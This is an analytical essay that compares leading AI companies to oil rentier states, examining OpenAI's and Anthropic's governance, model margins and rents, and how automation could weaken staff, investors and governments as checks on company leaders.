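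Suppose OpenAI eventually pays out $5 trillion, of which the old caps would have let investors keep $1 trillion. The charity would have received the other $4 trillion. Under the new rules, its 26 per cent stake would bring it $1.3 trillion, before any extra shares. These numbers are invented, and the charity is better off under the new rules if profits stay below the caps. But the caps were designed for the case in which AI earns almost unlimited sums, and in that case the public loses a great deal from the change.

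The foundation's main power over the leaders is to appoint the company's directors and remove them at any time. Its safety committee can also stop the company from releasing a model. On paper, this is about as much power as the board had in 2023. That year was the only real test of the board's power, and the directors had to reinstate Altman days after firing him. When the restructuring took effect, nearly all the foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, so overruling that board would mostly mean overruling themselves. The foundation has not publicly removed a director or blocked a release against Altman's wishes.

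### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic has separated control from money more thoroughly. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and elect four of its seven directors. The trust's single share carries no right to profits, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes, but the directors it chooses could.

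The seven co-founders hold another special share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining three directors. Each founder still at Anthropic has one vote on how to use that share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so any four of the seven can decide. Together they own about 1.7 billion ordinary shares, including some options, or roughly 9 per cent of the company. Zuckerberg has a larger stake and more votes, which he can use without anyone's agreement, while Amodei would have to persuade three of his co-founders.

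The founders gained this power only with the listing. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, citing two unnamed sources, reported that it was meant to protect them from outside shareholders. Before the listing, investors with preferred shares chose one director. The founders' votes now decide that seat too, so investors have lost their only guaranteed place on the board, even though they put in more money than ever.

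Nobody knows whether the trust would use its majority against the founders. One of its four board seats fell vacant in May 2026 and was still empty on 7 October (loops 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). During those months the trust's appointees held three of the six occupied seats, and Amodei had the power to break a tie. The trust could have restored its majority by filling the seat, but left it empty for at least five months. The agreement that governs the trust was also still secret in early October, so outsiders could not check who could change it.

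Anthropic's employees receive a class of shares with votes on a few matters and no right to profits, and Mowshowitz writes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If the trust's directors dismissed Amodei for recklessness, staff could therefore help to bring him back, as OpenAI's staff did with Altman in 2023, but through a formal vote. The same rule would protect Anthropic from trustees who made a serious mistake.

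The trust becomes more important as the founders leave. Once most have gone, their special share disappears and directors serve staggered three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Only about a third of the seats are then up for election in any year, which slows a hostile takeover.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but its public purpose is hard to enforce. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance the public interest against profit, so a member of the public harmed by an AI model could not sue on those grounds. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) quotes Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, who expects the real test to come when "the question of public benefit becomes costly". Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic will slow down developing more powerful models only if its competitors do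 the same, which suggests the company already finds the sacrifice too great to make alone.

### How fast each group could withdraw

The table lists what each group supplies to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The times are rough estimates, except for the weekend it took OpenAI's staff to organise in 2023.

| Group | What it supplies | How fast it could withdraw it | What weakens the threat |
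|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Research, engineering and sales | Days to weeks | Shares they have not yet earned; the difficulty of organising thousands of people |
| Investors | New money | At once for the next sale of shares or bonds, but they cannot take back what they paid | Several years' worth of cash, in Anthropic's case |
| Customers | Revenue | Within a month for subscribers; months for businesses under contract | No single customer supplies much of the total |
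| Suppliers | Chips, data centres and electricity | At once for new orders; years for existing contracts | Suppliers own shares in the company and want its orders |
| Governments | Contracts, legal approval and courts | Days to weeks for contracts and court orders; months to years for laws | They want the technology and the tax revenue |

Suppliers look like the most dangerous group, because an AI company cannot run its models without them. Amazon and Google provide much of Anthropic's computing, and Google sells a rival model. But each also owned more than $100 billion of Anthropic's shares at the offer price, so cutting it off would damage one of their own largest investments. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, which all make chips or run data centres, bought the $26 billion of shares sold privately, and they will get much of that money back as orders. Business partners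 mostly hold shares without votes, so they have little say over how Anthropic behaves, but they do have power over the price and over who gets scarce chips first.

A falling share price may affect a company more through its staff than through its investors. Investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion in a week in October, and the price then rose by a third on the first day of trading. Neither change affected who controls the company, but a long fall would make it more expensive to pay staff in shares, as it did at Meta.

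Governments have had the clearest effect on who controls these companies, even though they supply little of the money. In December 2024 OpenAI planned to end the charity's control over the company. It gave up that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states and could have sued to stop it. They allowed the restructuring that October on conditions that included the charity's power to appoint directors. Without these two officials, OpenAI's staff and investors might now have a company that no charity controls.

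Government pressure doesn't always make a company more careful. Anthropic has been in conflict with the Pentagon over how the military can use its models, and in that dispute the company was the side that wanted limits. A customer as large as the Pentagon can withdraw its contracts quickly.

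## The market for AI models: is the income a rent?

Oil let some rulers stop depending on their merchants because, for decades, it sold for far more than it cost to pump. The leaders of an AI company could ignore their staff and investors only if selling AI left them a similar surplus. The Intelligence Curse, a series of online essays about AI and political power, predicts that the companies that build advanced AI will become "the new rentiers" and take a share of all economic activity. These companies already collect money much as a rentier state does. Whether that money is a rent depends on what the models cost, how soon rivals match them and how much of the surplus goes to suppliers.

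### Beblawi's three conditions

Beblawi wrote his conditions for states, but they apply fairly easily to AI companies. Outsiders must pay the rent, and most of an AI company's customers are outsiders because they neither work for the company nor own it. Nearly 12,000 organisations each spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Amazon and Google are not entirely outsiders, however, because they supply and partly own Anthropic as well as reselling its models.

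The money must also go directly to the government or, in this case, the company. Customers pay Anthropic rather than its employees, so its revenue is unlike the remittances that Egyptians abroad sent home. But the cloud companies that resell its Claude models keep a fee, and OpenAI reportedly owed Microsoft about 20 per cent of its revenue in 2025.

The final condition is that only a few people take part in producing the rent. Anthropic earns millions of dollars per employee, so it meets this condition if only its own staff count. But its models also depend on chip designers, factory workers in Taiwan and builders of data centres. Oil states have suppliers too, but pumping Gulf oil costs little compared with its price. Computing cost Anthropic 55 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, and 201 per cent a year earlier, according to *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its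 soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026).

So an AI company roughly meets all three conditions, but so does a small software firm with customers abroad. Beblawi could assume that oil income was mostly rent, but it is uncertain whether AI income is.

### What is left after running the models

An AI model earns a rent only if its revenue exceeds the cost of the computing power that answers customers' requests plus the cost of developing the model before the first sale. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates both costs for OpenAI during the four months when GPT-5 was its main model. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) gives comparable figures for Anthropic. The table is in billions of dollars.

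| Company and period | Revenue | Cost of running models | Revenue left | Cost of developing models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August to December 2025 | 6 | 4 | about 30% | 5 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | 1.16 | 1.02 | 12% | at least 1.20 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 16.29 | 2.38 | 85% | at least 5.93 |

OpenAI's development cost is its research spending in the four months before GPT-5 came out. Anthropic's is the estimated cost of the computing power it used for training, research and its own work during the same half-year, excluding salaries.

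OpenAI's and Anthropic's running costs are not quite comparable. OpenAI's include the cost of serving free ChatGPT users, which made up 40 to 50 per cent of the total. Without that cost, OpenAI would have had at least 60 per cent of its revenue left after running costs. Anthropic's exclude free access, which cost it at most $640 million in the first half of 2026. Including that would lower its margin from 85 to about 81 per cent.

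Anthropic's high margin is also recent. Epoch AI, the research institute where Sevilla and his colleagues work, cites press reports that put the margin at 40 per cent for all of 2025. OpenAI's fell from 40 to 33 per cent that year, according to Dubach's blog post *AI Models Are the New Rebar*. Anthropic had bought much of its computing power 12 to 18 months ahead, and demand then grew much faster than its capacity. Each dollar it spent on computing brought in $0.40 at the start of 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026.

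### Quasi-rent

Economists call this kind of margin a quasi-rent, meaning income above running cost that must still repay an earlier investment. Alfred Marshall coined the term for the income from machines.

Suppose a model earns 100 over its life, and costs 80 to train and 40 to run. The company loses 20 overall, even though it has 60 left after running costs, a margin of 60 per cent that looks like the oil king's rent. Once the company has trained the model, it is still right to sell it, because withdrawing it would not bring back the 80. We therefore can't tell from a large margin whether the company earned a rent.

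If the same model had sold on the same terms for twice as long, it would have earned 200 and cost 80 to run. That leaves 120, of which only the 40 above the training cost is rent. In this example, whether the model makes a loss or earns a rent depends only on how long it sells.

GPT-5 appears not to have earned back its research spending. OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research before the release. In the four months before OpenAI replaced the model, it had about $2 billion left after running costs. At that rate, GPT-5 would have needed ten months to repay the research, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months. If we also subtract salaries, marketing and office costs, OpenAI roughly broke even before counting any research. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that any method of assigning research costs to one model is somewhat arbitrary, and that work on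 GPT-5 probably helped with later models. They compare leading models to infrastructure that loses its value very quickly.

Anthropic's figures for 2026 look better. After running costs, resellers' fees and marketing, it had about 66 per cent of its first-half revenue left, or roughly $10.8 billion. It had spent about $4.1 billion on training in 2025 and at least $5.9 billion on computing for research, training and its own use in the first half of 2026. The $10.8 billion roughly covered these eighteen months of spending, part of which was for models it had not yet released. The comparison excludes salaries, but it suggests that Anthropic's models may have begun to earn a true rent.

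Very little of this rent became profit. Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026 because it spent heavily on staff, sales and future models. It lost another $567 million in the third quarter, after a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without the charge it would have made about $1.4 billion, or 8 per cent of revenue.

Even a quasi-rent can free a leader for a while. The investors who paid the 80 cannot demand it back, so he can spend the 60 in cash as he likes. But if he doesn't spend it on a better model, his customers will soon leave. Oil rulers also have to reinvest, as the decline of Venezuela's old fields showed, but an AI company may have only a few months to do so.

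### How long a model stays ahead

Nobody can copy an oilfield. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies can produce oil only where it lies, whereas AI companies present their product as something every country can "grow". *The Intelligence Curse* makes the opposite comparison, that oil runs out and AI does not. Both are true, but a company earns its rent on its own models, which eventually lose their advantage.

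The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen fast. Using a model about as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, cost $20 per million tokens (short pieces of text) in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024, a fall of roughly 19-fold a year. Dubach cites a higher estimate from Epoch AI, a median fall of 50-fold a year. Work that cost $1,000 a month would cost about $53 a month a year later on the lower estimate and $20 on the higher one.

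Falling prices do not rule out a rent, because running costs have fallen as well. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, cut the cost of a task by about 40 per cent compared with Opus 5 "while preserving our margins". Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), but that was only about 5 per cent of second-quarter revenue.

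Customers also pay much more for the newest models. Commenters on the LessWrong forum post *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters* compared Claude Opus 4.7, at $25 per million output tokens, with DeepSeek's V4 Pro, at $3.48 after a temporary discount ended. Both came out in April 2026. V4 Pro is open-weight, so anyone can download and run it, and many firms can compete to offer it at close to its running cost. Most of the sevenfold difference is therefore a premium for a better or more trusted model.

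How long that premium lasts depends partly on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, measured this gap with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests. They found an average lag of four months over the first five months of 2026. An estimate from October 2025 gave three months.

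Other figures suggest a longer delay. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 152.7 on the index. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.4 seven months earlier, a difference within the margins of error. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, estimates that leads on tests have a half-life of six to 12 months. By any of these estimates, GPT-5's lead would not last much longer than the ten months it needed to recover its research costs.

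The leading model changes even faster. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the index for about a year after March 2023, and the next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and that the median model held it for about seven weeks.

These counts overstate how quickly companies lose the lead, because the new top model often comes from the company that already led. By Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI had the best model on general sale almost continuously from December 2025 to mid-June 2026, while replacing its own leading model three times. By mid-June its lead over Anthropic was only 0.3 points, too small to mean much.

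Leading the index may not matter much to customers. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, when OpenAI led. PitchBook argues that leads on tests fade but the cost of switching does not, because large customers have built Claude into their own systems. Customers who were already with Anthropic a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. This shows that they use it more, but not that they would stay if a rival offered something equally good for less. Anthropic's growth slowed to 47 per cent in the third quarter, and Mowshowitz attributed this partly to a period when its models compared less well with rivals', which suggests that customers do pay attention to quality.

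### The chip makers' share

Most of the very large rents from AI go to companies other than those that sell the models. NVIDIA, which designs most of the chips that run AI, reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter ending 25 October 2026, $107.6 billion of it from data centres. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) gives its gross margin as 74.8 per cent and its net income as $65.3 billion, which is nearly twice Anthropic's revenue for nine months.

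More of Nvidia's margin is likely to be rent, because its net income already excludes the cost of designing its next chips. But net income can also include investment gains, and Nvidia owns shares in AI companies whose value has risen sharply.

Nvidia may have to share more of the surplus. At the end of the quarter, it had promised its suppliers $390 billion, up from $279 billion three months earlier, mainly because it signed long contracts for memory chips. It also has competitors. About half of the computing named in Anthropic's prospectus is on chips designed by Google, which gives Anthropic an alternative to Nvidia but sends much of the money to a rival.

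Other groups also take a share. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on accounts that a journalist obtained and the Financial Times verified. OpenAI also gave its staff $6 billion of stock that year, an average of about $1.7 million each. Customers gain whenever prices fall faster than costs. AI companies in 2026 are a little like the governments of oil-producing countries before the 1970s, which had something very valuable to sell while international companies kept most of the rent.

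### Why the rents might last

One argument for lasting rents is that chips will stay scarce. Anthropic says that it has always had more demand than computing power to meet it. A company that booked capacity early can then charge high prices while paying older, lower ones. But in the third quarter Anthropic needed more than it had booked. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that it spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing, which cost "significantly more" than its long contracts. The supplier took the benefit of the shortage, and Anthropic's margin before share-based pay and the donation charge fell from 19 to 15 per cent.

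Anthropic has since increased its commitments to $900.9 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). If the shortage continues, these contracts could be very profitable. If it ends, Anthropic still owes Google and Amazon minimum payments, whether or not it uses the capacity. Google and Amazon, which own data centres, are better placed to profit from scarcity. If AI companies' margins hold up when early contracts end and they have to pay current prices, that would show they can keep this rent, while shrinking margins would show that it belonged to the suppliers.

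Companies might also keep their strongest models to themselves. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to the public and a variant, Claude Mythos 5.2, only to vetted organisations working on cybersecurity and biomedical research. Rivals find it harder to imitate a model they cannot use, and public rankings may not include it, so the best companies' true lead could be longer than four months.

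However, a restricted model also has fewer buyers, so keeping it private produces a rent only if the company can earn more by using it than by selling access. The company might use the model to design drugs or write software that competes with its customers' products. Evidence of such a rent would be a company earning much of its revenue from goods and services made with models it refused to sell. Anthropic currently earns its revenue mainly from access to Claude and applications built on it, according to Financial Express.

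If there are only a few sellers, they could also earn rents without any of them staying ahead, because customers would have little choice. Sevilla and colleagues add that companies could specialise, or build models that learn about each customer and so become harder to leave. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) predicts that AI companies will raise prices once they have public shareholders who want higher profits. But a company can't charge much more than an open-weight model costs unless its own model is clearly better. If a company raised the price of an old model and kept its customers, that would be good evidence for this kind of rent.

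The argument with the largest consequences is that one company's AI will speed up that company's research so much that nobody can catch up. Anthropic writes in its prospectus that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Suppose a follower is four months behind and AI doubles the speed of the leader's research but not the follower's. After a year, the leader has made two years of progress at the old pace and the follower one, so the gap has grown to sixteen months. If AI doubles the speed of both, the gap is still four months of work at the old pace, but the follower can now do that work in two months. General acceleration would therefore shorten leads and leave each company even less time to earn back the cost of a model.

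Anthropic's own account fits the second case better. Mowshowitz writes that the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it does not use AI to improve AI, which would make doing so more a requirement for staying in business than a way to escape competition. A leading company may also choose not to use its advantage. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that it had delayed training a powerful model because of security concerns.

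If one company were pulling away from its rivals, its lead would last a year or more and keep growing, and it would keep its prices up while they cut theirs. GPT-4 is the only model that has led for that long, and OpenAI had few serious competitors at the time. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024.

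## A fully automated AI company: where the comparison holds and where it fails

An AI company could stop needing most of its staff well before it earned a lasting rent. Its leader would still have rivals and enormous computing bills, but would no longer have to keep thousands of engineers happy. The idea that AI could make powerful people less accountable comes mainly from two 2025 works, both mostly about governments and citizens. A few writers have since made a narrower claim about the leaders of AI companies. The evidence from oil states supports one of these claims more than the other.

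### The claim about governments

Drago and Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that governments and companies look after ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in money, through taxes or profits, and they affect who stays in power, by voting or threatening to revolt. AI that could do nearly every job would remove the first reason. Governments would get their money from companies that own or use AI, so a better-educated population would no longer raise their revenue.

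A common objection is that people will always want humans in some jobs, such as teaching. Drago and Laine accept that parents may want human teachers, but doubt that governments would keep paying for the schools. As a rough test of how far the change has gone, they compare sources of government revenue. Company taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 per cent of Norway's and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. If other governments' revenues start to look like those of the oil states, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse has begun.

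*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that people influence governments and markets both through deliberate acts, such as voting, striking and boycotting, and because these institutions cannot run without them. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP goes to pay for work, and consumer spending equals about 70 per cent, so the economy mostly consists of people making things for other people. If AI did most of the work, households would have less to spend and strikes would lose their force. Governments that lived on taxing AI profits would, like rentier states, have less reason to give citizens a say. Nobody has to plan this, because each company or government that replaces people may only be trying to keep up with its competitors.

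The evidence from oil is fairly reassuring for democracies. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies avoided the harm. This matches the broader finding that oil helps existing autocrats more than it creates new ones. Drago and Laine still expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because an oil state needs people to run its army and offices, and a state with advanced AI might not.

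### The claim about company leaders

The narrower claim is that a leader whose AI systems do the work does not need to listen to staff. Drago and Laine provide much of the reasoning. Technology companies offer high pay, free meals and laundry because they need scarce workers who could join a competitor or start one. AI could change this through what they call "pyramid replacement". A company first hires fewer junior people, because AI does their work for less. In a bad year it lays off those it still has. Better systems then replace the managers, until only the top executives remain.

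Full automation would remove the loyal engineers around a chief executive, but it might remove him too. In the last stage, which Drago and Laine call their most speculative, the board decides that AI runs the company better and dismisses the executives. An oil ruler, by contrast, usually has no one above him who could replace him with AI.

The writer Garrison Lovely makes the claim about staff most directly in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*. He points out that AI researchers are helping to build systems that could do their own jobs, and that if they succeed, their leverage "goes away first". *AI safety has 12 months left*, a LessWrong post, applies the same reasoning to people who work on AI safety. Their threat to leave works only if it creates a problem the company cannot solve some other way, and it weakens as AI takes over more of their tasks.

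The history of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, shows how much staff can win from a company before automation. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed that armed forces would never use the technology and that an independent ethics board would govern any human-level AI. By Lovely's account, the board met once, in 2015. The founders tried to break away in 2017, but stayed after Google raised their pay and share awards, along with those of their staff. This resembles the spending effect, and it worked even on people whose labour Google badly needed.

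Staff across Google later won one clear victory, when the company let a Pentagon contract called Project Maven lapse in 2019 after widespread opposition. In 2024 Google fired 50 employees who had protested against a contract with the Israeli government. In 2026 more than 600 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive to refuse classified work, but Google still signed a deal that allowed the Pentagon "any lawful use" of its AI.

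A letter that threatens nothing leaves w at zero, however many people sign it. OpenAI's staff got their way in 2023 because they threatened to leave. DeepMind's British employees seem to have drawn this conclusion, since they voted to join a union and discussed "research strikes". In these, they would keep making small updates but stop work that significantly improves Google's main models. According to Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026), DeepMind was struggling in August to keep its top researchers and contain the revolt over defence work. The staff could still hurt Google, though they had not yet stopped the contract.

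### A worked example

The withholding condition, w × T > C, shows which groups would lose power. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company earns 100 a year and its staff want an independent ethics board. The leader values the freedom he would give up at 15. If the staff left, the company would lose half its income, or 50, during the year it needed to replace them, so he concedes. Some years later, AI systems can do nearly all of the work, and the company could fill the gap in about five weeks, a tenth of a year. A walkout would now lose the company only 5, so he refuses.

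The table applies the same calculation to the other groups. T is the company's income, except for investors, where it is the new money the company wants from them each year.

| Group | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 0.05 × 100 = 5 |
| Investors | 0.8 × 30 = 24 | 0.8 × 5 = 4 |
| Customers | 0.4 × 100 = 40 | 0.4 × 100 = 40 |
| Suppliers | 0.3 × 100 = 30 | 0.5 × 100 = 50 |
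| Governments | 0.6 × 100 = 60 | 0.6 × 100 = 60 |

Any of the five groups could win the ethics board before automation, but staff and investors can't afterwards. The rows can't be added together, because several groups could stop the same income.

Staff lose power because AI replaces them, so w falls. Investors lose power only if the company covers its costs from income, so that T falls. An automated company might well need more chips and keep raising 30 a year, in which case investors would still hold 24. Suppliers gain because the company now spends money on computing instead of wages.

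Customers keep all of their power in this example, but they may not use it for an ethics board. Forty per cent of the business might move to a rival for a better price. If only a quarter of those customers would leave over how the leader governs the company, the threat is worth 10, which is too little. Staff at Google and OpenAI have used their power over such questions, while large customers mostly use theirs to get lower prices. Automation could therefore remove the people most likely to object to a leader's conduct, even if he still depends on others.

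The staff's power may not fall smoothly as a company automates. If AI takes over 95 of every 100 jobs, the last five people may run something that everything else depends on, like the Iranian oil workers who closed a shared pipeline. Each of the five could hold more power than any employee did before, until AI takes over their jobs too. A leader would have good reason to choose them for loyalty and pay them well.

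A strike also hurts an AI company more slowly than an oilfield. A model keeps answering customers after the people who built it leave. The loss comes months later, when rivals have better models, so a leader who expects to automate research by then can wait out the strike.

### Law and ownership

An oil ruler usually controls the courts, the police and the army, whereas the leader of a company is subject to courts and police that others control. Officials in two American states kept OpenAI under its charity's control, and a lawsuit in Delaware has delayed Meta's new shares. Neither the officials nor the lawsuit relied on the company needing workers, so automation does not directly weaken this legal power.

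It could do so indirectly, if the government comes to need the company's AI. Lovely describes how the Trump administration labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to sign a Pentagon deal without limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The United States had previously used that label only for companies tied to hostile governments. Anthropic's Mythos model then turned out to be so good at hacking that federal agencies depended on the company more than ever, and both sides were reportedly looking for a settlement. A government that relies on a company to defend its computers will hesitate to close it down, whether the company is resisting a dangerous request or a sensible rule.

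Regulators may also find it harder to see what a company without staff is doing. In *Beware of the billion-dollar business with zero employees*, Davis (2026) thinks governments could still control companies run entirely by AI systems with labour, antitrust and consumer law, and could require the companies' owners and directors to be identifiable humans. But he also cites the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki, who doubts that any single government could regulate such companies, because they can easily move their registration elsewhere.

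A company's income also belongs to its shareholders, and its directors have legal duties to them, whereas nobody can sue a sultan for spending oil money on palaces. On paper, shareholders' rights would survive full automation because they do not depend on anyone's labour. But enforcing them requires information. In Brazil, voters punished corrupt mayors when auditors published their findings before the election. Much of the information about a company comes from its employees, as when Jan Leike publicly complained about safety at OpenAI in 2024. A fully automated company might have nobody inside it who would tell an auditor where to look.

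Shareholders also protect the public only as far as they care about it. They would sue a leader who wasted their money, but probably not one who made them rich by evading a safety rule. Where the leader holds most of the votes, as Zuckerberg does at Meta, the other shareholders have to rely on the courts.

### Customers, chips and votes

Customers can switch AI companies, sometimes within a month, more easily than citizens can leave a country. Rulers of oil states also had customers, but oil is much the same wherever it comes from, so when one buyer refused to deal with a country, another bought its oil. When customers leave an AI company, its income falls until it finds new ones.

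Automation across the whole economy could change who these customers are. The investor Marc Andreessen has argued that AI companies will want to sell to as many people as possible, just as Tesla wants to sell cars to everyone. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher, replies in the letter *AI Risk and the Resource Curse* that Tesla sells cars only to people who earn enough to buy one. If AI takes most people's jobs, they will not be paying customers for long. Ng is writing about citizens' rights, but his argument also applies to company leaders. As households lose income, more of an AI company's revenue would have to come from other companies and from governments. Customers as a group would keep their power, but a few very large buyers would hold most of it. Drago and Laine also expect AI companies to enter their customers' businesses, which would leave fewer outside customers.

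The need for chips and electricity is probably the check on an AI company's power that would last longest. Oil rulers also depended on outsiders, since foreign companies ran most of the oilfields until the 1970s, but they ended that dependence by taking over the fields in their own countries. An AI company can't seize a chip factory in Taiwan. To replace it, the company would need its AI to design, build and supply such factories, which requires robots as well as software. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine expect robotics to lag and slow the transformation of the physical world. Suppliers might not use their power to restrain a leader, though, because they mostly want to sell to him.

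Finally, staff never had a vote, whereas Kuwait's merchants won a council for six months and citizens in many countries have constitutions. Employees of AI companies have power mainly because their skills are scarce, and when that ends they will have almost nothing else to protect them. The cases of Kuwait, Qatar and Norway suggest that they should ask for formal rights while they are still hard to replace. Brookings' *Researchers united* suggests that staff press for an elected representative on the company's board and for works councils, which executives in some countries consult about decisions. DeepMind's union members want an ethics body and an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds.

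Some of these rights would not outlast automation. A company without workers would have no one to sit on a works council or use a right to refuse work. A right to appoint a director would last only if it belonged to something permanent, such as a trust, or came with shares that people keep after they leave. Staff bargaining now should therefore probably care less about rights attached to their jobs than about who will control the company once the jobs are gone.

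### When the government lives on AI companies' taxes

The law is a strong check on a company as long as the government doesn't depend on the company's money. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, explain why it might. Governments now raise more from taxing work than from any other source. Irwin and colleagues use a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that such taxes could raise:

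maximum labour tax revenue ÷ GDP = (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of national income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how much taxable pay shrinks in response to tax. Suppose ε is 0.5, an invented value. If workers receive 60 per cent of national income, as they roughly do in the United States, the government can raise at most 0.6 ÷ 1.3, or 46 per cent of GDP, by taxing pay. If AI cuts the workers' share to 10 per cent, the maximum is 0.1 ÷ 1.05, or just under 10 per cent. Rich countries spend far more than that, so they would have to raise the rest elsewhere, most obviously from AI companies.

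This reverses the withholding condition, because the government is now the one that needs the money. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a government spends 100 a year and one AI company pays 20 of that in tax. The company could move half of its taxable profit to a country with lower taxes. If it objects to a safety law that is worth 4 to the government, the government would lose 10 in tax by insisting, so it drops the law. The old tax bargain still works in this case, but the taxpayers who get a say are AI companies. Bates and Lien's point about mobile wealth applies too, because although an AI company's data centres can't move, Irwin and colleagues note that multinational companies routinely transfer ownership of intangible assets, such as software, to branches in low-tax countries.

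Delaware is a small example of a government funded partly by companies. According to Davis, it gets about a quarter of its budget from incorporation-related fees, and any company that dislikes its law can register in another state. Yet Delaware's officials were willing to restrain OpenAI. One reason may be that so many companies pay the fees that losing one would reduce revenue only slightly. A government that relied on taxes from three or four AI companies would be much more vulnerable to losing one.

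Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens, the units in which companies measure and sell the output of AI models. Companies would pay the tax in the country where the customer used the tokens. At a rate of 10 per cent, they would owe 10 cents on each dollar of sales, and moving profits abroad would not reduce the bill. Cloud providers would count the tokens and report them. But the tax would apply only to final consumers, and Anthropic, for example, earns much of its revenue from businesses. Amazon and Google, which would count some of the tokens, also own large stakes in Anthropic. A successful token tax would raise revenue without making the government less dependent on AI.

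Kulveit and colleagues see a further danger in how the government spends the money. If it supports people who have lost their jobs, they come to depend on the state, as Kuwait's merchants came to depend on the emir. A policy that protects people from AI companies could leave them with little power over the government.

The government might instead take over the companies, as oil-producing states did in the 1970s. That would end the company leader's independence and give the state both the income and the AI systems, the situation Drago and Laine fear most for citizens of autocracies. So the claims about leaders and governments partly conflict, because a leader strong enough to resist the state keeps it from living off his company on its own terms.

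### Where oil understates the danger

Rulers of oil states still need people to produce the oil, as the strikes in Iran and Venezuela showed, and they need others to protect them. Full automation would remove this dependence on people.

Kulveit and colleagues make a similar point about soldiers and police. A government cannot do too much harm to the communities its forces come from, because the forces might overthrow it or stand by while others do. Individual soldiers and officers can also refuse an order. AI systems that replaced them would have no families in those communities. Engineers are a similar check on a company's leaders, on a smaller scale. A leader who wanted to hide a dangerous test result or secretly use a model against a rival would need some of them to cooperate, and any of them could refuse or tell a journalist.

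Better surveillance would weaken the threat that produced schools and clinics in Oman. Drago and Laine give three reasons to doubt that citizens of an autocracy with advanced AI could repeat Oman's experience. The ruler would still have no financial reason to care about them, he could go back to repression later, and AI would help him find opponents early and defeat them with cheap drones. In the invented example of the threatened ruler, schools and clinics costing 50 were worth 200 to him while rebels were close to winning. If surveillance left the rebels almost no chance, the same programme might be worth only 10 to him, so he would keep the money.

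*The Intelligence Curse* supports this with a historical example from a study of how weapons shape societies. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with it, and that elite ruled. Iron was common enough to arm large armies, and power and wealth spread more widely. AI that needs the most expensive chips would resemble bronze, while good models that anyone can download would be closer to iron. AI currently seems to fall between the two, because freely available models trail the best ones by only a few months, but running them on a large scale still takes a great many chips.

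Oil also runs out, and some countries seem to become more democratic as their production falls. Drago and Laine argue that states living on AI revenue would never need to prepare for such a decline. The argument works well for governments, which could tax whichever company was ahead, but less well for any one leading company, whose models soon fall behind.

### Critics and replies

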